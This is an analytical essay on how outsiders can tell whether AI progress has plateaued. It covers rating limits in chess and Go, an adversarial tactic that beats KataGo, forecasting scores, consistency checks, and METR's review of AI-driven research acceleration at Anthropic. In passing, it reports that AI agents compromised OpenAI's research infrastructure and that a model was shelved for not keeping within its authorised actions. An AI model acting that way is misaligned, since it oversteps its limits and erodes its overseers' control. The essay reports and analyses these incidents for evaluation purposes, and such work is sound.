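In games, results against opponents can show whether a system is improving without a human judge. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating, the best any person has achieved, was 2,882, while leading programs are rated above 3,600 on lists compiled from games between computers. The size of that gap is only approximate, because programs rarely play serious games against people and so little connects the two rating lists. Comparisons between programs are much more reliable, and can reveal improvements that no grandmaster could establish by studying the moves. Stockfish's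 developers reported that version 17 of their chess program, one of the strongest, was up to 46 points stronger than version 16, which corresponds to scoring about 57% against it.

People can measure improvement far above human level, provided the rules decide who wins. But in chess this measure becomes less sensitive as programs get stronger, because a draw counts as half a win for each side and strong programs draw most of their games from ordinary starting positions. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish in 2017, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% puts it only 100 Elo points ahead. A program that won two games and drew 98 would be just 7 points ahead.

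A draw in chess affects a rating in the same way as an assessor's guess, by pulling the result towards 50%. Draws are easier to detect, though, because a guess looks like any other vote. If there are too many draws, organisers can start games from positions that favour one side and have each program play both sides, so that the better program wins more often. They can also give the older program extra thinking time and record how much it needs to match the newer one. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even these methods will eventually stop separating the programs, because their play will have no room left to improve.

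A high rating can hide a serious weakness. The Go program KataGo had an excellent rating and was much stronger than any professional when Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports that their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won without playing Go well, and an early version lost easily to human amateurs. Its best tactic was to let KataGo surround a group of stones and then encircle the surrounding stones, a danger that KataGo failed to detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, learned the tactic and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

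KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the early version of the program that beats KataGo, so a single rating cannot represent their relative strength. KataGo's rating accurately summarised its results against opponents who played normal Go, but those opponents had all missed the same weakness. Tom Tseng and colleagues tried several defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), with limited success. Newly trained attackers got past all of them, mostly with variations of the same attack.

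A system's rating can keep rising while a gross weakness remains unchanged, so a rising rating does not rule out a plateau in dependability. To tell whether systems are becoming more dependable, evaluators would have to keep training new attackers and record how much effort each successive system takes to break.

Contests of this kind cover only a small part of what people use AI for. One system can attack a computer network while another defends it, and no one has to judge the result, but there is no such contest between two legal opinions or two research plans.

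### Events and experiments

Unlike most judgements, forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters averaged 0.081 in October 2025 and the best language model averaged 0.101.

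Small improvements in forecasting are hard to detect because luck also affects the scores. Suppose every event in a set has a true chance of 70%. An older system forecasts 60% for each event, and its successor forecasts 70%, the best possible forecast. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, will be about 0.22 and 0.21. Telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 340 questions, and if the older system had forecast 65%, it would take more than 1,300. Testers must also wait for the events to happen before they can score the forecasts. They can avoid the wait by using past events, but the outcomes may already be in the model's training data.

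A score may also stop improving because the systems have learned everything there is to know about the questions. In the example, 0.21 is the limit set by chance, but an outside observer would not know that the true probability was 70%.

Laboratory experiments can check a system's predictions without relying on human judgement, as in CASP, a protein-prediction contest. Every two years, its organisers ask teams to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to the accuracy of the measurements, so above that level an apparent mistake may be a laboratory error. CASP showed improvement clearly for as long as the systems were less accurate than the instruments.

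Experimental results can also depend on an assessor's judgement, because someone or something has to interpret the data. In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, working from AI's suggestions, reported making 41 new materials out of 58 attempted. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that it had made none, largely because the automated analysis had mistaken known compounds for new ones. The error was noticed because people could still interpret the data better than the machine.

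### Catching contradictions

People who don't know the right answer to a question can still notice when a system gives two incompatible answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this idea to test systems by asking logically related questions and looking for answers that could not all be right.

The researchers found contradictions even where the systems were very strong. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, sometimes gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules, such as mirror images. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse again, which is impossible. A model asked to make bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to his criminal record. The researchers could identify these contradictions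 without knowing the best chess move, the future sports record or the right decision on bail.

Paleka and colleagues developed the method further in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) by measuring contradictions in money. If a system gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, an opponent can bet against both. Each bet costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if that candidate loses. At least one must lose, so the opponent spends 80 cents and collects at least a dollar. The size of the guaranteed profit shows how serious the contradiction is. Forecasters with fewer contradictions generally also had better Brier scores once the events had happened, so testers may get an indication of accuracy without waiting years for the outcomes.

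The correlation could weaken if developers began training for consistency, because a system can be perfectly consistent and useless. For example, a system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about whether an event will happen. Two bail decisions can also be consistent and both unjust. The check is therefore better at exposing errors than at measuring ability, and a system that no longer contradicts itself may or may not still be improving. Still, the check is one of the few methods that can be applied to judgement tasks, and it requires few resources.

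### Where people can still judge

For much of the work that matters in AI research, none of these methods replaces an expert's opinion, so METR's researchers had to grade the evaluations that Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design.

The staff found none of the designs useful, yet Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar was a lower standard than usefulness, since a design might be competent and still test nothing that METR needed to know.

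The change in grade is more informative about a plateau than the finding that no designs were useful. That finding would have been the same in both years, even though the graders evidently thought the newer designs were better. But two verbal grades a year apart are a very coarse measure, and they would not have shown if progress had stopped during that year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

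In METR's other judgement task, scoring philosophical arguments, the standard of comparison has to come from human opinion in some form. If a model's judgement became better than that standard, its scores would start to differ from it, and the model could lose marks as a result. This probably distorts the results only slightly at present, because models are still below the human level.

OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that its researchers can still tell good work from bad. OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement, experiment planning and software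 quality, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. The researchers are catching at least some of those mistakes, but nobody can count the ones they miss, and Wen's assessors would also have reported few problems.

On this evidence, human assessors are still better than the systems at designing evaluations, weighing philosophical arguments, planning research and judging whether software is well made. Whether they are also better at literary prose is disputed. thezvi still finds AI remarkably bad at it, while Chakrabarty's experts preferred imitations by specially trained systems, though only in short passages. In all these areas, good assessors could, for now, tell if progress stopped, provided someone paid them to grade successive systems on the same tasks. Their grades would be noisy because, as Lee points out, people already struggle to judge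 long, open-ended work by other people.

In chess, Go and parts of mathematics, systems have surpassed the people who assess them, but their results can still be checked against the rules of the game or with a proof checker. These same automatic checks let developers use rewards to train systems past human level in those fields. Assessment is harder when a system becomes better than its assessors at work no machine can check, perhaps because better pretraining has improved its judgement generally. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's researchers in research decisions may be an early sign of this, although experiments can still show, in time, whether the model or the researchers were right.

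## What outsiders see and what laboratories know

Even the best assessors can grade only the systems they can access. For most people that means released models, so the public record can stay flat while companies hold back better ones. It can also keep rising for a while after capability has stopped growing.

A laboratory's public releases can keep improving after its research has stalled, a possibility people rarely consider. Suppose a laboratory has three finished models, each better than the last and all better than anything public, and releases one every two months. If its research stopped today, its public models would still improve for another six months. Anthropic was in roughly this position in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August–September and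 in September–October. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, describes all three as better than any model the public had seen. Some such models are never released. Anthropic disclosed one of them, Model 2, in its August risk report and had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Flat by decision

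In late September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by the third week of November. From those dates alone, an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had spent the gap of more than two months failing to build a better model or had built one it was unwilling to release.

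OpenAI has also interrupted training. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to further restrictions. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in OpenAI's analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

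A chart of Astra's progress that August might have flattened because of a security rule, even though nearly all the chips were still in use. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI published the figures. Otherwise, they would have had to take the company's word for the reason, and caution is a more flattering explanation for a delay than failure. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September and cited safety. That is believable given the earlier incidents, but a company that had reached a real limit could give the same reason.

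### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the fullest outside look at a laboratory's private record. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts thezvi reprints, they saw benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, surveys of staff, spending on AI agents, and records of which employees had contributed which advances. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

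METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was highly uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

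The main public evidence is Anthropic's own benchmark index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models, and that almost every version showed the rate roughly doubling.

The index could overstate progress on messier work, but it could also understate it elsewhere. METR pointed out that Anthropic's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even as AI was helping to solve problems that had been open for decades.

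Employees perceived a much larger effect, estimating in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company to the same extent. If the employees were right, something else must have been severely holding the company back. It seems more likely that they were exaggerating, in which case working inside a laboratory is a poor substitute for measuring its progress.

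### With and without the unreleased models

Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, but the unreleased models also change the shape of the line.

The public models alone are consistent with a single jump in capability, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. Suppose one company makes a jump worth six months of ordinary progress, and another doubles its pace on the same day. Six months later they are level, each having made a year's worth of progress. After a year, the first has made 18 months' worth and the second 24. An observer needs models built well after the jump to distinguish it from a faster pace, and in October 2026 the most informative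 ones were inside Anthropic.

Toby Ord thinks part of the acceleration was a one-off jump, because Mythos came from a much larger training run and larger runs usually bring such a gain. Allowing for this, he puts the lasting pace at about 1.4 times the old one. If the past year brought 1.9 years of progress at the old pace, the jump would account for roughly half a year of that. This matters for a plateau because repeating the jump would require funding for a still larger training run.

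Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. According to Rodriguez, METR found that the redacted evidence made the doubling more credible. This is a fair answer to Ord if METR has read that evidence correctly, but outsiders can't check whether it has.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR offers catching up as one explanation. Another is that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, the world's best models have accelerated less than Anthropic's have. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast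 doubt on it, but ended up convinced that it was right.

### AI's share of the credit

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then multiply its progress by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), the figure that the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts.

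The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano object that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Naam adds that their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

This does not necessarily contradict METR. A laboratory can spend more on staff, data and experiments, and on running AI agents as research assistants, even if its training compute grows no faster than before. An economist would count the money spent on agents as an input, while METR would count what the agents achieve as a contribution from AI, so both could be describing the same spending.

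For a plateau, it matters more whether the extra progress would continue if spending stopped growing. Anthropic's pace should fall back once its budget levels off if it has just been buying more of everything, but some of the gain should last if better models make each dollar of research more productive. METR's data on agent spending and on the sources of past advances would help answer this, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

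METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next twelve months, whether in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data, and found no evidence of a significant one. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is probably the best-informed attempt by outsiders to foresee a plateau, and even with eleven weeks of access they could not rule one out.

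### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and worsen the risks that worry METR.

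He has a point, and it creates a lasting difficulty for anyone trying to recognise a plateau. The evidence that best explains why progress is speeding up or slowing down is also what competitors most want. This had been much less of a problem for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. But the exercise examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, and knowing that is of little use for building a better model.

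Full publication would not have removed all the uncertainty in Anthropic's case either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Without METR, outsiders would have had to rely on Anthropic's own summaries. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubled the pace of its research progress. In August its public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was true, but readers couldn't have known from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic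 has since acknowledged, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a survey with too small a sample. In both cases the concern was that Anthropic had understated how far AI was speeding up its research. A company about to sell shares would have at least as strong a motive to be vague about a stall.

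### Steep or flat: success on real research tasks

Internal benchmarks still consist mostly of well-defined tasks, but OpenAI has also published estimates of how often agents succeed at work its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, agents' unaided success rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

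Naam's reading of the same release is much more pessimistic. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. For Google, which published a similar chart for a single period, he puts the figure at about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's chart and the capabilities index are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times his figure.

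The success rates and Naam's 16 minutes are compatible. As a rough check, one can treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range, and draw METR's S-curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2.0 times |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
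| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubles every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon takes about 19 months to double. Someone who followed only the 80% horizon might reasonably suspect a plateau.

The two horizons differ because the curve became flatter as well as higher. In March, each doubling of task length halved the agents' odds of success, but by October it cut them by only 37%. Agents had improved a great deal on long tasks but much less on short ones, where they already succeeded most of the time. Because the curve is so flat, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the October horizon by a factor of eight.

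Curves drawn through two points are crude, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of tasks used to draw the curves. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he also raised his figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But the October curve implies 87% success on tasks of seven or eight minutes, close to the 86% that OpenAI reported for tasks under 15 minutes.

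Naam's adjustment matters because failures of that kind cap the success rate an agent can reach. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect agent gets only 80%, however short the tasks. An 80% horizon could then stop growing because of how people write requests, even if the systems themselves had not reached a limit. Naam finds that allowing for these problems hardly changes his conclusions, but the problems would matter more as agents got closer to the cap.

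Part of the gap between Naam's figures and METR's exists because METR times newcomers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or seven to eight months of progress at a doubling every four months. A delay of that length would hardly be a sign of a plateau. Naam's stronger argument is that the gap at 80% success is growing.

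OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November releases, according to Naam, so it is safer to compare March with October within the November release than to join the two charts. In September, OpenAI reported success and human intervention separately, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The November figures in TechRadar count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. If agents succeed at 40% of long tasks but need help with half of those, the first method gives 40% and the second gives 20%, so a chart that switched methods would show a fall in the success rate even if performance had not changed.

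Even if the method stays constant, the tasks get harder because OpenAI's researchers give agents more complex work as the agents improve. Success on tasks of a given length could therefore level off while ability kept rising. Spending also changes. OpenAI valued the median researcher's daily use of agents at more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. If both releases calculated this value in the same way, it roughly quadrupled in two months, and some of the improvement may have come from extra computing power.

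### What an outsider would need

Dated scores for unreleased models would probably help most, if companies included the models they had abandoned. A score reveals much less about how to build a model than the evidence Anthropic redacted, so McCandlish's argument is weaker here. Even if companies published the scores three months late, outsiders would learn that progress had stopped three months after insiders did, and a company could no longer conceal this by releasing older models gradually.

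Compute figures would help to explain why scores have stopped rising. If scores level off while a company keeps using more compute, it may be reaching a technical limit. If its compute use falls first, a pause or a shortage of money is more likely. Total compute isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because a restriction on one model can leave the total almost unchanged, as OpenAI's figures for August show.

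Success rates on real tasks would be much more informative if every developer calculated them the same way, covered a full range of task lengths, and stated the cost. Each developer should also keep a fixed set of old tasks and run every new model on them. Otherwise outsiders can't separate a change in the agents from a change in what people ask them to do.

Companies could still publish these numbers selectively, so someone independent has to see the originals and be free to report a problem. On 15 October, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own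 practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

Those are better terms than outside evaluators usually get. Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators needs its approval to publish, and Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could release. The companies also choose their own evaluators. An arrangement with one company can show only whether that company has stalled, and others may still be advancing. METR's exercise in the spring covered four developers at once. If METR repeated it every six months and published each company's best internal score, outsiders could follow much of the frontier without learning how any company trained its models.
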